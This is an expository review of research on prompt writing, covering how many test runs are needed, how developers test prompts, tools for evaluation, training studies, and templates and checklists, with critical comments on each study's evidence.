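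Five clean runs are fairly good evidence that a prompt doesn't fail 40% of the time, but weak evidence that it doesn't fail 10% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is under 10%, a person needs 29 clean runs, the same number that Yang and colleagues' formula gave for finding the trip advisor's missing visa rule. If one run fails, the person needs 46 runs in total. As a rough rule, the failure rate after n clean runs is probably below 3/n.

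Someone with less at stake can accept weaker evidence. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before testing, one clean run gives a 19% chance that the true rate is under 10%, and six clean runs raise that chance to 52%. Six runs might be enough for a prompt that drafts internal emails, but not for one that answers customers' questions about visas.

Comparing two versions of a prompt takes even more runs. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 80% at the usual level of statistical significance, a developer needs about 80 runs of each version. Fewer runs can reveal a large improvement, but most edits to a prompt that already works fairly well have smaller effects.

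### Repeating a request and varying it

Those 29 runs could all use the same request or 29 different ones. Repeating one request shows how much the output varies by chance, while using different requests shows whether the prompt works for the range of things people will ask.

Repeating one domestic request, for example, would never reveal the trip advisor's missing visa rule. If a fifth of real requests are international, a random sample of 14 has about a 96% chance of including at least one.

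If the developer tries 20 different requests once each and the advisor fails on one, they can't tell whether that request always causes trouble or the run was unlucky. A sensible approach is to start with varied requests and then repeat the ones that failed. Someone writing a single toast has only one request, so they only need to repeat it.

The arithmetic also holds only if the test requests resemble real ones and the developer hasn't already adjusted the prompt to suit them. A developer who edits a prompt until all 29 test requests pass knows only that it handles those 29, and needs new requests to estimate how often it will fail in use.

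### How developers test their prompts

People who build prompts into software have more reason to test them than the beginners with their recipe bot, since other people will depend on the result. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 of these developers for *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts*. The developers had a median of 8.5 years of programming experience and had written a median of ten such prompts. Most looked at their latest prompt during the interview, which would have helped them remember how they wrote it.

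Liang and colleagues describe prompt development as "rapid and unsystematic". A developer typically started with a basic prompt, formed a belief about the model from its outputs, added a rule and ran the prompt again. Six developers described making more or less random changes when something went wrong. Eight had seen a prompt get worse during development, often because new requirements made the model ignore old ones. One developer got shorter explanations of code for an imaginary sixth grader by adding that sixth graders don't really like reading, but had no idea why this worked.

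The developers sometimes held contradictory beliefs about models. Nine put examples in their prompts to get better results, while three avoided examples because they thought the model would copy them too closely. Each belief could be right for some tasks, but a developer who has looked at only a few outputs can't tell whether it will hold for the next prompt.

Some developers did test on a larger scale. Liang and colleagues list 13 who judged outputs by hand and nine who ran their prompts automatically on larger sets of cases; five did both. One developer tried three or four examples by hand, then ran 50 to 100 cases once the evaluation was set up. A prompt that fails one time in ten would pass four examples 66% of the time, but would pass 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The counts of developers come from what they happened to mention in interviews, so more may have tested automatically.

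Developers also had practical reasons for judging by hand. The creator of a tool for summarizing voice memos tested it by talking to a phone for ten minutes and checking whether the summary made sense, a test that would be hard to automate. Another developer used a second language model to score outputs and estimated that about one failed test in ten was the scoring model's mistake.

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in the records of 243 established open-source projects, so its evidence doesn't depend on memory. Additions made up 30.1% of the edits and removals only 8.8%, so prompts tended to grow. Developers mentioned the prompt in only 21.9% of the messages that accompanied these changes, and most of those messages were little more than "Update prompts". Someone deciding later whether a sentence was safe to delete would often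 have no record of why it was there.

The researchers tried to rerun prompts from before and after a documented change in 101 projects, but found suitable test cases or example inputs in only seven. In four of these, the outputs changed as the developer had intended. In two they didn't change, even though one of the edits had added examples, and in one the model added content nobody had asked for. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often edits work. The shortage of suitable projects is more informative, though missing tests only partly explain it. Many prompts also contained blanks that the software filled with user input or database records, which the researchers didn't have.

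Some edits introduced commission errors. One developer cut the code a model should write at a time from 400 lines to 150, but left in a later instruction to "Generate the next 400 lines". Another prompt asked for chapters that were "not short" and then added "Keep it short!" Rereading the whole prompt after the edit would have caught both errors without any test runs. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed only 15 such inconsistencies, about 1% of the changed prompts, though the language model they used to pick out candidates may have missed some.

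More recent surveys suggest that people still do most of the judging. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the developers of 86 agents in production or pilot use and found that 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. Three quarters of teams had no formal benchmarks and instead used expert feedback or compared versions on live users. Human evaluation can still be systematic, since an expert can grade 200 varied outputs against a fixed list. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found conventional software tests in 87.3% of 157 open-source agent projects, but evaluation, benchmark or adversarial test files in only 49.7%. The presence of these files doesn't prove that anyone runs them after changing a prompt.

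Professionals seem to test more systematically than beginners, though the difference is smaller than one might expect. Nearly half of the developers Liang and colleagues studied described large-scale tests, while none of the ten beginners used the testing tool they were given. But the developers had real products to maintain, so the difference may be due more to their job than to their expertise.

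### Vibe checks and scores that don't help

Practitioners call an informal trial of a model or prompt a "vibe check". Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in 2025. Twelve started with vibe checks, and 11 were trying to turn their habits into a repeatable procedure, though most of those 11 had not got as far as they wanted. The habit is also common outside product teams. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), 82% of 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, said they had judged models by trying their own prompts.

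Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to language models and that researchers should support them instead of trying to replace them. This is convincing for qualities such as humour, which no standard metric captures well. But subjective judgements can still be made systematically. A designer of a creative-writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, marked each line out of ten for whether it sounded like a real person speaking, and recorded the marks in a large spreadsheet. The marks were still personal opinions, but the designer could use them to compare prompts on more than the last output they had read.

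Collecting more outputs doesn't necessarily show what to change. Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One pointed out that a score of 4.6 out of ten is little help if nobody knows what caused it. A tester found another team's chatbot patronizing. The team hadn't noticed this and accepted the criticism, but couldn't tell whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. In a product that also searches documents, the problem may not come from the prompt.

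One practitioner linked every test to a particular requirement so that a failed test showed which requirement wasn't met. This narrows the search, but the developer still has to find an edit that fixes the problem and rerun the other tests to check that they still pass.

### Tools that show more than one output

Several research tools make it easier to look at many outputs. *ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2023) presents a visual toolkit that shows the steps of an evaluation together on one screen. Its example, which tests whether a model resists hidden instructions in its input, took 15 minutes to build, which is quick for an experiment but much longer than reading one reply.

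PromptAid (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2023) is a tool that scores a prompt on 20 test items, shows which ones it got wrong, and suggests different keywords, paraphrases and examples. Ten computer science graduate students with little experience of language models used both PromptAid and a plain text interface to improve prompts for sorting news articles by topic. They rated PromptAid as less mentally demanding and were more confident in the prompts they wrote with it. One said that with the plain interface they couldn't tell whether a prompt was doing well on a single article or on many.

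That participant had identified the right problem, but the extra confidence may not have been justified. In a demonstration of the tool, replacing "label" with "topic" in a prompt raises its accuracy from 60% to 70%, and a paraphrase raises it to 80%. The prompt was tested on only 20 articles, so each gain amounts to two more articles classified correctly. Anyone who tries many wordings and keeps the one with the highest score will also tend to pick one that did well on those 20 articles by chance. The study compared the two interfaces mainly through participants' ratings, and its models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, were already old in 2023.

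*Botender*, by contrast, looks for situations that a prompt's writer hasn't considered. Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2025) designed it for members of online communities who want to write instructions for a shared chatbot. A language model looks for phrases in the instructions that are ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unwanted effects on the community. It then invents a message that would expose the problem and shows how the bot would reply. For example, given an instruction about "inappropriate language", it might write a borderline message that members would disagree about.

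The researchers had 90 people each review one of nine bot instructions, along with five test cases from Botender and five ordinary ones. Most reviewers thought the Botender set revealed more ways to improve the instructions. Their ratings of individual cases differed less, averaging 4.1 for Botender's and 3.5 for the ordinary ones. Cases chosen to cause trouble are good for finding faults, but they can't show how often the bot will fail in normal use, because they aren't typical messages.

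Kuo and colleagues then had 31 people in six communities on Discord, a chat platform, use Botender for five days. Participants said that 59% of their edits addressed specific cases and 37% addressed general issues. Botender generated 95% of the 800 test cases they saved.

Botender participants tested far more than the beginners with the recipe bot, but the tool required them to test. They had to run the test cases and vote on at least one before saving an edit, and voting on a generated case also saved that case. The researchers paid participants $100 each and asked them to create or edit a proposal every day. Nearly all said they wanted to keep using the tool, but the study ended too soon to show whether they did. It also didn't measure whether the bots improved.

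None of these studies shows people taking up systematic testing voluntarily over a long period. Botender removes two likely obstacles, since users don't have to invent the cases or remember to rerun them. Testers interviewed by Van der Maden and colleagues found grading outputs boring, which may be a third.

### Revising in ordinary conversations

Most people who use a chatbot write prompts only for their own use, and they revise by replying. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in January 2026, using a language model to record which of 11 behaviours each contained. In 85.7% of the conversations, the user built on earlier replies to refine the work instead of accepting the first response.

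This figure overstates how common revision is, because the sample contained only conversations with several exchanges and so excluded people who accepted the first answer and left. "Refining" also covers carefully planned changes and repeated attempts to reword the same sentence, so the figure doesn't show how much of the refining was trial and error.

People who refined the work were also more likely to question the model's reasoning (17.9%, compared with 3.2% of those who didn't) and to point out missing context (22.8%, compared with 5.7%). Anthropic recommends staying in the conversation partly for this reason. But the data are correlational, and longer conversations give people more opportunities to do all of these. A difficult task could also lead to more revision and more questions.

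About one in eight conversations produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, program or interactive tool. In these conversations, people gave more direction but did less visible checking.

| Behaviour | Conversations with an artifact | Conversations without one |
|---|---|---|
| Refines the work | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Clarifies the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Specifies a format | 42.8% | 28.3% |
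| Points out missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questions the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Anthropic suggests that people may question a polished result less because it looks finished. That would be a problem for anyone who left out a requirement, because an app with a tidy screen can still lose its tasks overnight. However, the differences are only three to five percentage points, and they come from one company's users, who were probably early adopters. Anthropic also notes that some artifacts depend less on facts, and that people may check artifacts outside the chat. Someone who asked for a TODO app would naturally test it by adding a few tasks, which the conversation wouldn't record. A written report can't be tested this way, so less checking would be more worrying there, but Anthropic's figures combine documents and programs.

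## What experience and training change

People who write prompts every day see many outputs go wrong, but they can seldom tell from a bad output what caused it. A student whose function fails a test, for example, learns that something is wrong, but not that the prompt left out a fact about rounding. How much people learn from practice may therefore depend on whether they get feedback more specific than the output itself.

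### Practice at stating requirements

In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied 30 people who had little experience of writing complex prompts. They randomly assigned 15 to practise stating requirements and 15 to follow an ordinary prompting tutorial. Before and after the training, each person had 20 minutes to write prompts for two small applications, a chat assistant and a game.

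The participants saw each application working, as a playable game or a few sample conversations, and had to write a prompt that would reproduce it, so they didn't have to decide what it should do. The researchers chose applications with unusual features, because a model can produce an ordinary game of tic-tac-toe from the name alone. For example, their version of Connect 4 crossed out the winning cells, so a complete prompt had to mention this.

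Each score was the average of two percentages: the share of the application's requirements that the prompt stated correctly, and the share of its features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt. Someone who correctly stated half the requirements and got 30% of the features would score 40%.

Both groups trained for 40 minutes on the same two applications, a customised Tetris game and an email proofreader. The control group watched a 20-minute YouTube tutorial on clear instructions, personas, formats and examples, and then practised alone with ChatGPT. The other group described the requirements to a tutoring program built on GPT-4o and wrote no prompts during training. The program compared their descriptions with a correct list and responded to the most serious mistake.

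The tutor gave three kinds of feedback. A chatbot hinted at what was missing or wrong, for example by asking "What's on top of the board?" when the learner had left out the title. When the learner stated a requirement correctly, an expert's version of it appeared in a document beside the chat. For Tetris, the tutor could also produce a game that contained the learner's mistake. Someone who wrote only that keys should move the pieces might get a game that let the pieces move upward.

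These faulty games are easier to learn from than ordinary outputs. The tutor made each one by changing a correct program as little as possible, so the learner could be fairly sure the fault came from their own description. In an ordinary chat, a fault could also come from the phrasing, the model or chance. The researchers checked a sample of the tutor's responses and judged 88.6% of them right, including those where it correctly gave no feedback.

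The trained group's average score rose from 21.9% to 40.9%. The control group started at 24.8% and gained only 0.7 percentage points. Omission errors in the trained group fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per person, while commission errors rose from 0.5 to 0.7. That rise is small, and people who state more requirements have more chances to get one wrong. The best score in the trained group was 63%, so participants still left many requirements unstated after training.

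The groups also revised their prompts differently. At the end, participants ran their prompt for the chat assistant in ChatGPT and could change it after seeing the output. In the control group, five people changed nothing, eight edited only wording or grammar, and two changed a requirement. In the trained group, eight people made meaningful changes to requirements. Of those eight, five fully succeeded, two made some progress, and one introduced a mistake. The training seems to have reduced aimless rewording as well as omissions, though almost half of the trained group made no meaningful change to a requirement.

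It is less clear which part of the training worked. The groups practised different things, but they also got different help, since one had a tutor that had the answers and the other had only ChatGPT. A stricter comparison would have given the control group equally precise corrections on the techniques in their tutorial. Ma and colleagues suspect that the feedback was crucial, because they think the control group's first prompts were so incomplete that the outputs gave few clues about what to fix. One participant in that group said, "if ChatGPT doesn't get it, I might not be patient". The trained participants also spent longer on their prompts (19 minutes against 14) and wrote more (796 characters against 458), so some of the gain may come from extra effort.

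The study took an hour and a half, so it did not measure whether the improvement lasted. The participants also had a finished application to copy, and the training taught them to notice and describe its features. That skill would help someone reproduce a demo, but not decide what kind of retirement toast they want.

### What an optimizer and a newer model could add

Ma and colleagues found that training helped people more than a prompt optimizer, a program that rewrites a person's prompt before the model uses it. They ran the participants' prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular optimizer in OpenAI's GPT Store. It made the prompts more fluent and halved commission errors from 0.6 to 0.3 per person, but it filled in few of the missing requirements, reducing omission errors only from 4.4 to 3.9. The control group's gain rose to 7.3 points with the optimizer, while the trained group gained 19.1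 points without it.

The optimizer could add requirements that most games share, such as a message for a tie. But it never added the crossed-out winning cells to any of the 51 prompts that didn't mention them, because it had only the prompt, not the game the person was looking at. It also introduced errors. Five people asked for a list labelled with letters, and it gave four of them numbers instead. In two prompts, it treated "interactive" as a request for a web application, which was harder to build and worked badly. Prompt Maker is a simple tool that doesn't examine outputs, so a better optimizer might have closed more of the gap.

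The researchers then gave the same prompts to o3-mini, a newer model that reasons before it answers. The trained group's gain grew from 19 to 23 points, and the control group's from 1 to 2. This widened the trained group's advantage, which should have shrunk if a better model could guess what people had left out. The newer model was better at doing what the prompts asked, so people who had asked for more of the right things benefited more.

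Connect 4 shows the difference most clearly. Prompt completeness barely correlated with game quality for GPT-4o (0.10), but the correlation was 0.67 for o3-mini. With GPT-4o, people who asked for visual features tended to get a graphical game, while others got a plain text version. The text version always announced whose turn it was, even when the prompt did not ask for it. Of the six people who asked for the announcement and got the graphical version, only one received it. A more complete prompt could therefore produce a game with fewer of the desired features. Both models are old now, and a current one might handle the graphical version without losing other features, but it still could not infer the crossed-out cells from a prompt that left them out.

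Across all the tasks, output quality fell as omission errors rose (a correlation of −0.49 for GPT-4o) but had almost no relation to commission errors (0.05). Ma and colleagues conclude that models can correct inaccurate requirements but struggle to fill in missing ones. The conclusion about missing requirements is convincing, but the one about inaccurate requirements is less certain because participants averaged fewer than one commission error each, too few to reveal much of an effect.

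### Lessons with weaker results

Two other experiments were less successful. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) tested a 45-minute lesson that would fit into an ordinary class. They analysed results from 55 engineering students, most in their first year. Some learned to prompt for code by describing a function's input, its output, the steps between them and any unusual cases. The others spent the same time learning to read Python code. Before and after the lesson, the students worked out what each of eight functions did from sample inputs and outputs, and wrote prompts for them.

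The prompting group's scores rose by 10.8 percentage points and the other group's by 1.1. Adjusted for earlier experience, the difference was about three quarters of a problem out of eight (95% confidence interval from just below zero to about one and a half problems), which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The lesson probably helped a little, but only the prompting group had practised on problems in the same format as the test, so familiarity could explain some of the gain. The first author also designed and taught all the lessons.

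The students' confidence grew more than their scores. On a scale converted to percentages, confidence in using language models for programming rose by 35.4 points in the prompting group. It also rose by 21.9 points in the Python group, which had learned nothing about prompting and whose scores had hardly improved. Just attempting the test problems may have made everyone feel more capable.

Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, gave 29 journalists in Switzerland a two-hour course. It covered revising prompts, the risks of using AI, and techniques such as giving examples and asking the model to reason step by step. Before and after the course, the journalists used ChatGPT-3.5 to turn a summary of a scientific article into a social media post of up to 280 characters. Their ratings of their own expertise rose from 3.38 to 3.72 out of 7. Their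 ratings of ChatGPT's helpfulness fell from 4.93 to 4.76, though this could be chance. In interviews, they compared its style to a "secondary school dissertation".

An expert scored the posts' accuracy without knowing which were written before the course, subtracting points for errors and adding them for depth. One article was about psychiatric hospital treatment and the other about gun violence.

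| Article | Average accuracy before the course | Average accuracy after the course |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital treatment | −2.31 | −1.08 |
| Gun violence | −0.15 | −1.06 |

Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the effect of training depends on the difficulty of the article, but a difference between the two groups of journalists could be a simpler explanation. Each journalist wrote about one article before the course and the other after it. The group that wrote about gun violence before the course and hospital treatment after it had the better average on both articles, by 0.91 and 1.23 points. If that group contained more careful writers, the results would look much the same even if the course had no effect. None of these differences was statistically significant. A separate panel of 285 readers also saw no significant change in any of ten qualities, including clarity and engagement.

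The three experiments may have come out differently because of the feedback participants received. The length of the training can't explain the difference, since the journalists had the longest course and benefited least. Ma's trained group got a response to each mistake. Tran's students saw whether the code from their prompts passed its tests, so they could tell that something was missing but not what. The journalists learned general techniques much like those in the tutorial that didn't help Ma's control group.

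The tasks also left different amounts of room for improvement. A customised game has many features that a prompt can omit, and Ma and colleagues counted them. A journalist who pastes in an article's summary has already supplied most of the facts, and can fix the post by hand before submitting it. The expert's marks depended partly on details such as the study's limitations, which are hard to fit into 280 characters. All three experiments were small, and they differ in too many ways to be sure which difference mattered.

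### Learning from use, or just staying

Most people never take a course, so whatever they learn comes from use. Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, based on conversations from one week in February 2026. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, and 4 points after further adjusting for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation. Longer-standing users were also more likely to work through a task with Claude in several steps, and less likely to hand it over in one instruction.

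Anthropic takes this as possible evidence that people learn by doing, but acknowledges that early users may have been more skilled from the start and that dissatisfied users may have left. A made-up example shows how much difference leaving can make. Suppose that 100 people sign up, half of whom succeed 80% of the time and half 60%, and that nobody ever improves. The average for new users is 70%. If 40 of the more successful people and 20 of the less successful ones are still there six months later, the average among those who remain is:

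(40 × 80% + 20 × 60%) / 60 ≈ 73%

The longer-standing users now look 3 points better, although nobody has learned anything. Anthropic's adjustments account for differences between tasks, but not for this kind of difference between people. Claude also judged which conversations succeeded, and it couldn't have known about a requirement the user never mentioned.

Following the same people over time can separate learning from selection. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) tracked 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. The most active users completed more of their tasks and wrote longer sentences than occasional users, but these differences were already present in their first conversations. Individual users' rate of completed tasks rose by only 0–2% and the complexity of their messages by 6–10%, while the differences between heavy and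 light users were about ten times as large. The typical conversation changed noticeably over the six months, mainly because new users arrived with different habits.

The measure of completed tasks is a poor guide to success. A language model assigned the labels, and two people who checked a sample agreed only 62% of the time. In WildChat, a public collection of chats, the researchers found that many users whose conversations were labelled incomplete had no definite task and had typed something like "Hi". The measure therefore partly reflects how concrete a request was, which suggests that heavy users were already asking for something definite when they arrived. The averages could also hide some people who improved and others who got worse.

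Users form habits of phrasing quickly. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the opening messages of 7,955 WildChat users, separating each task from the words around it. Regular users kept bringing new kinds of tasks but settled on two to four ways of asking within about five conversations. Those who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. For "hi", the figures were 21% and 0.4%. Users also didn't converge on a common style, which they would probably have done if they were all discovering what works best.

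Practice alone therefore doesn't seem to stop people from talking to a model as if it were a person, though politeness does little harm. Some of these users may simply be polite people. Their habits could still change somewhat, since they began experimenting again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The finding is about wording, so it doesn't show whether people learned to include more of the facts a model needs. Hicke and Tomlinson add that WildChat users are unusual and most resemble the heaviest users of Bing Copilot.

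If anything, prompts have become less explicit. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, though the two samples don't track the same people. Politeness declined, and the share of prompts that left the model to infer the requested action rose by 14.9 percentage points. Someone might now paste in an error message and assume that the model will offer a fix. Leaving out the obvious is often a sensible adjustment to better models, but people who get used to it could also start omitting things that only they know.

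### What experts still leave out

Experts write more complete prompts when they are shown the goal. In Ma and colleagues' pilot tests, novices scored 28% on average and experts got full marks, though the pilots had only ten participants in total. Among Tran's students, those with more programming experience also did better. Scores were 0.56 of a problem higher for each additional standard deviation of experience, slightly less than the estimated effect of the lesson. Programming experience probably helped students understand what each function did as well as describe it.

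*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that specifications with complete constraints led to fewer failures, and that adjusting for participants' skill in Python and familiarity with language models barely changed this result. The adjustment was unlikely to change much because the researchers had already balanced their groups on both measures. The result shows that complete constraints help regardless of who is in the group, but it doesn't rule out that experts are better at writing them.

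Professional developers still leave gaps when they write prompts. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), a model scored developers' prompts for code on eight qualities. The prompts made the main intent clear but tended to lack constraints, unusual cases and details of the context. After an hour with an automated tutor, the average score rose from 63.0 to 71.7. However, the scoring used the same model and set-up as the tutor's evaluator, so the developers may partly have learned what that evaluator scores highly.

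Much like the trip advisor's missing visa rule, these gaps concern conditions that matter only in some cases or that the writer takes for granted. Experience may even make the second kind harder to notice. A developer who has worked on a system for years knows which database must never go down, but has rarely had a reason to state it because everyone else on the team knows it too.

The developers who judged their prompts by a handful of outputs show that experience doesn't reliably prevent overgeneralization either. None of the three training experiments measured whether people became more careful about generalizing from a few outputs. Poor testing can itself cause omissions. Many of Ma's participants, especially those who didn't know Connect 4, never played the sample game to a tie, so they didn't see the tie message and left it out of their prompts.

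## Templates, checklists and clarifying questions

The people Ma and colleagues trained to state requirements still left many out. Templates, checklists and clarifying questions rely less on the writer's memory. A template has a field for each kind of information, a checklist lists what to look for in a draft, and a clarifying question comes from the model before it starts work.

### One holiday, three prompts

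Ghosh (2026), in *Less Back-and-Forth*, tested the request "Plan a vacation in Europe", which leaves almost everything open. The 5W3H template would break it into eight fields, five beginning with W and three with "how". Only the first is compulsory. A couple might fill it in like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | A seven-day itinerary with rough costs |
| Why | To see art |
| Who | Two adults, both vegetarian |
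| When | The second week of May |
| Where | Cities that are easy to walk around |
| How to do it | By train, with no driving |
| How much | About $2,500, not counting flights to Europe |
| How it should feel | Relaxed |

A template field helps only if it makes the user think of the right fact. A vegetarian couple filling in a field labeled "Who" could easily write "two adults" and forget to mention their diet.

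Ghosh's checklist has three items: the role or rules the model should follow, the context, and the format of the answer. The prompt written with it was a short paragraph requesting much the same trip, but it had no dates, which the "when" field would have prompted the writer to include.

For the clarifying version, Ghosh told the model to ask exactly three short questions before doing anything else. Unlike a general checklist, a model can fit its questions to the task, but three short questions are too few to collect everything in the table.

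Templates, checklists and clarifying questions all rely on the user to supply the facts. They differ in whether the template's designer, the user or the model has to detect that a fact is missing.

### The checklist comparison

Ghosh and two other people each ran one system (ChatGPT, Claude or Grok) on summarizing, explaining, planning and coding tasks. They scored the outputs for completion, correctness, compliance and clarity.

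| Prompt | Average score out of 8 | Average turns | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5.67 | 1.00 | 962 |
| Improved with the checklist | 7.50 | 1.00 | 683 |
| With clarifying questions | 6.67 | 1.96 | 937 |

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Each kind of prompt had only 24 trials, and the people scoring the outputs knew which prompt had produced them. Raw prompts took one turn because nobody sent the follow-up that a real user would have sent after a weak answer.

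The saving in tokens also depends heavily on two very long answers to raw coding prompts, one from Grok and one from Claude, which account for 41% of all tokens in the raw condition. Without the coding task for those two systems, the averages are about 615 tokens for raw prompts and 557 for checklist prompts.

The largest gain was in coding, where the average score rose from 4.67 to 7.83. One raw prompt was "Generate code for user input." The checklist version asked for a Python program that checks whether a string is a palindrome, ignoring spaces and letter case. No model could have guessed from the raw prompt that the user wanted a palindrome checker, so the gain mostly shows the value of saying what the program should do.

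Clarifying questions scored slightly higher than the checklist with Claude (7.38 against 7.25) but much lower with Grok (5.50 against 7.38). Grok's questions were often relevant, but its final answers sometimes strayed from the task, so asking a good question doesn't guarantee that the model will use the reply.

### Scores for the 5W3H template

Peng, who created the 5W3H template and the website that fills it in automatically, published three papers on the template in 2026. The first tested it only in Chinese. The second, *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026), used 60 tasks, such as writing a travel guide or a market analysis, in three languages. Three Chinese models received each task as a single sentence, as a template filled in by hand, as the same template in JSON, and as a template that DeepSeek-V3 had expanded from the sentence. DeepSeek-V3 then rated, from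 1 to 5, how well each of the 2,160 outputs matched the user's intent.

| Version of the request | Chinese | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.64 |
| Template filled in by hand | 4.61 | 4.23 | 4.44 |
| Template filled in by a model | 4.49 | 4.23 | 4.39 |
| Hand-filled template as JSON | 4.09 | 2.45 | 3.39 |

In English, the single sentence did significantly better than the hand-filled template. The scoring may partly explain this, because the judge had a long list of stated conditions to check for the template, whereas for the single sentence it had to infer what the user probably wanted, and almost any competent travel guide would fit. Peng also ran the single sentences with a setting that makes outputs more random, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt format.

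The third paper, *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026), repeats the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It adds two popular templates, CO-STAR (context, objective, style, tone, audience, response) and RISEN (role, instructions, steps, end goal, narrowing). The single sentence averaged 4.46, the machine-filled 5W3H template averaged 4.93, and CO-STAR and RISEN each averaged 4.98.

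Peng suggests that dividing a request into parts matters more than which parts one chooses. That could well be true, but the three averages are so close to the maximum of 5 that the scale can hardly show a difference, as Peng acknowledges. The same ceiling makes it hard to interpret the finding that weaker models gained most. Gemini rose by a full point and Claude by only 0.22, but Claude started at 4.78 and could not have risen further.

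### What people thought of templates

Peng's third paper also reports a study of 50 people. Each chose a task and did it three times with their usual chatbot, using one sentence, the template as the website had filled it in, and the template after they had edited it. Average satisfaction rose from 3.16 to 3.66 and then to 4.04 out of 5. Participants reported needing 1.62 rounds of conversation with the template, compared with 4.05 without it.

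Everyone used the versions in that order, so by the time they edited the template they had already seen two answers to their question. Someone who wrote a new sentence each time might also have been happier with the third answer. Peng calls this a fundamental limitation. In addition, the participants rated their own satisfaction, and almost two thirds worked in technology. A comparison group that revised its prompts three times without a template would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

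Some comments are more informative than the ratings. One participant had to design a survey about responding to floods and hadn't known where to start. Filling in the template's fields led them to decide on the survey's purpose, audience, timing and length. The template helped them work out what to ask for as well as write it down.

Xu, Ma and Chen (2026), in *OOPrompt*, describe a more flexible tool that turns a rough request into a set of properties, such as "destination" or "tone". Users can edit each property separately or divide it into smaller ones. Twenty people tried an early version, and eight of them returned to test the finished one on three jobs:

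- reporting a late project to colleagues, a manager and an angry stakeholder
- planning a retreat in Denver for 50 people
- arguing about whether to spend money on stocks or a trip around the world

Seven of the eight participants preferred OOPrompt for the retreat, and five found it more efficient for the reports. It helped much less with the argument, because they couldn't easily divide a line of reasoning into properties and went on typing long sentences. Several also complained about delays while the tool called one model after another.

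These are opinions from interviews, and nobody scored the prompts or outputs independently. The eight participants had also chosen to come back, and they always tried plain prompting first. Xu and colleagues chose this order because people who started with OOPrompt would already know what a prompt should contain when they moved to plain text. That is a reasonable concern, but practice with plain text could also have helped people use OOPrompt.

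Separate fields can also cause new commission errors. One participant in the earlier study asked for a story with a happy tone and a good ending, then changed the ending to a bad one but forgot to change the tone, which produced a strange result. The participant might have noticed the conflict if the two instructions had been close together in a short paragraph.

### Separating layout from information

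A filled-in template usually adds both labelled fields and more facts to the original request, so either could explain an improvement in the output. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to write the same facts as ordinary prose and compare that version with the template. For the holiday, the prose would include the seven days, the trains, the budget and everything else in the table, but without the labels.

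*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) shows why this control matters, though it studies the format of a model's answers rather than of a person's request. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7% of a set of hard mathematics problems after a short instruction to think step by step, but only 52.5% when it had to fill in a detailed JSON form. The control, a prose instruction that asked for the same steps as the form, gave 80.7%, so about 8 of the 36 points lost came from the longer instructions and 28 from the form. Much of the 28-point loss occurred because Haiku ran out of space before finishing.

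Studies of input format mostly find that layout matters much less than information. In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025) had ten models check whether medical reviews followed a reporting guideline. The models averaged 45.2% accuracy without the guideline's checklist and between 78.7% and 79.7% with it. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between plain text, JSON, XML and Markdown versions of the checklist. But all four versions were checklists, so the study doesn't compare a list with a paragraph.

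Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, compared the same rules written as Markdown, plain text, prose or a table. Five models wrote short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid, and a program checked the results. Compliance with Markdown stayed within about 5 percentage points of compliance with plain text, and no format was consistently better. With 80 rules, prose and tables also made little difference to four of the models, but Gemini Flash did 10.7 points worse with prose than with plain text and 15.0 points worse with a table. It often produced a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay.

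The number of rules had a far larger effect. With 10 rules, the models followed all of them in 59% to 94% of essays, depending on the model. With 40 rules, they did so in 9% to 31% of essays, and with 80, in at most 2%, whatever the layout. Most holiday plans don't need 80 rules, but a company that keeps adding fields to its template could run into this problem.

A bad layout can still make results worse. In Peng's second paper, the JSON version scored 2.45 in English and the labelled-text version scored 4.23, though both held the same information. Some OOPrompt users saw a model explain a JSON object instead of doing the task it described. Kataoka and colleagues had no such trouble with JSON, perhaps because it held reference material rather than the request itself.

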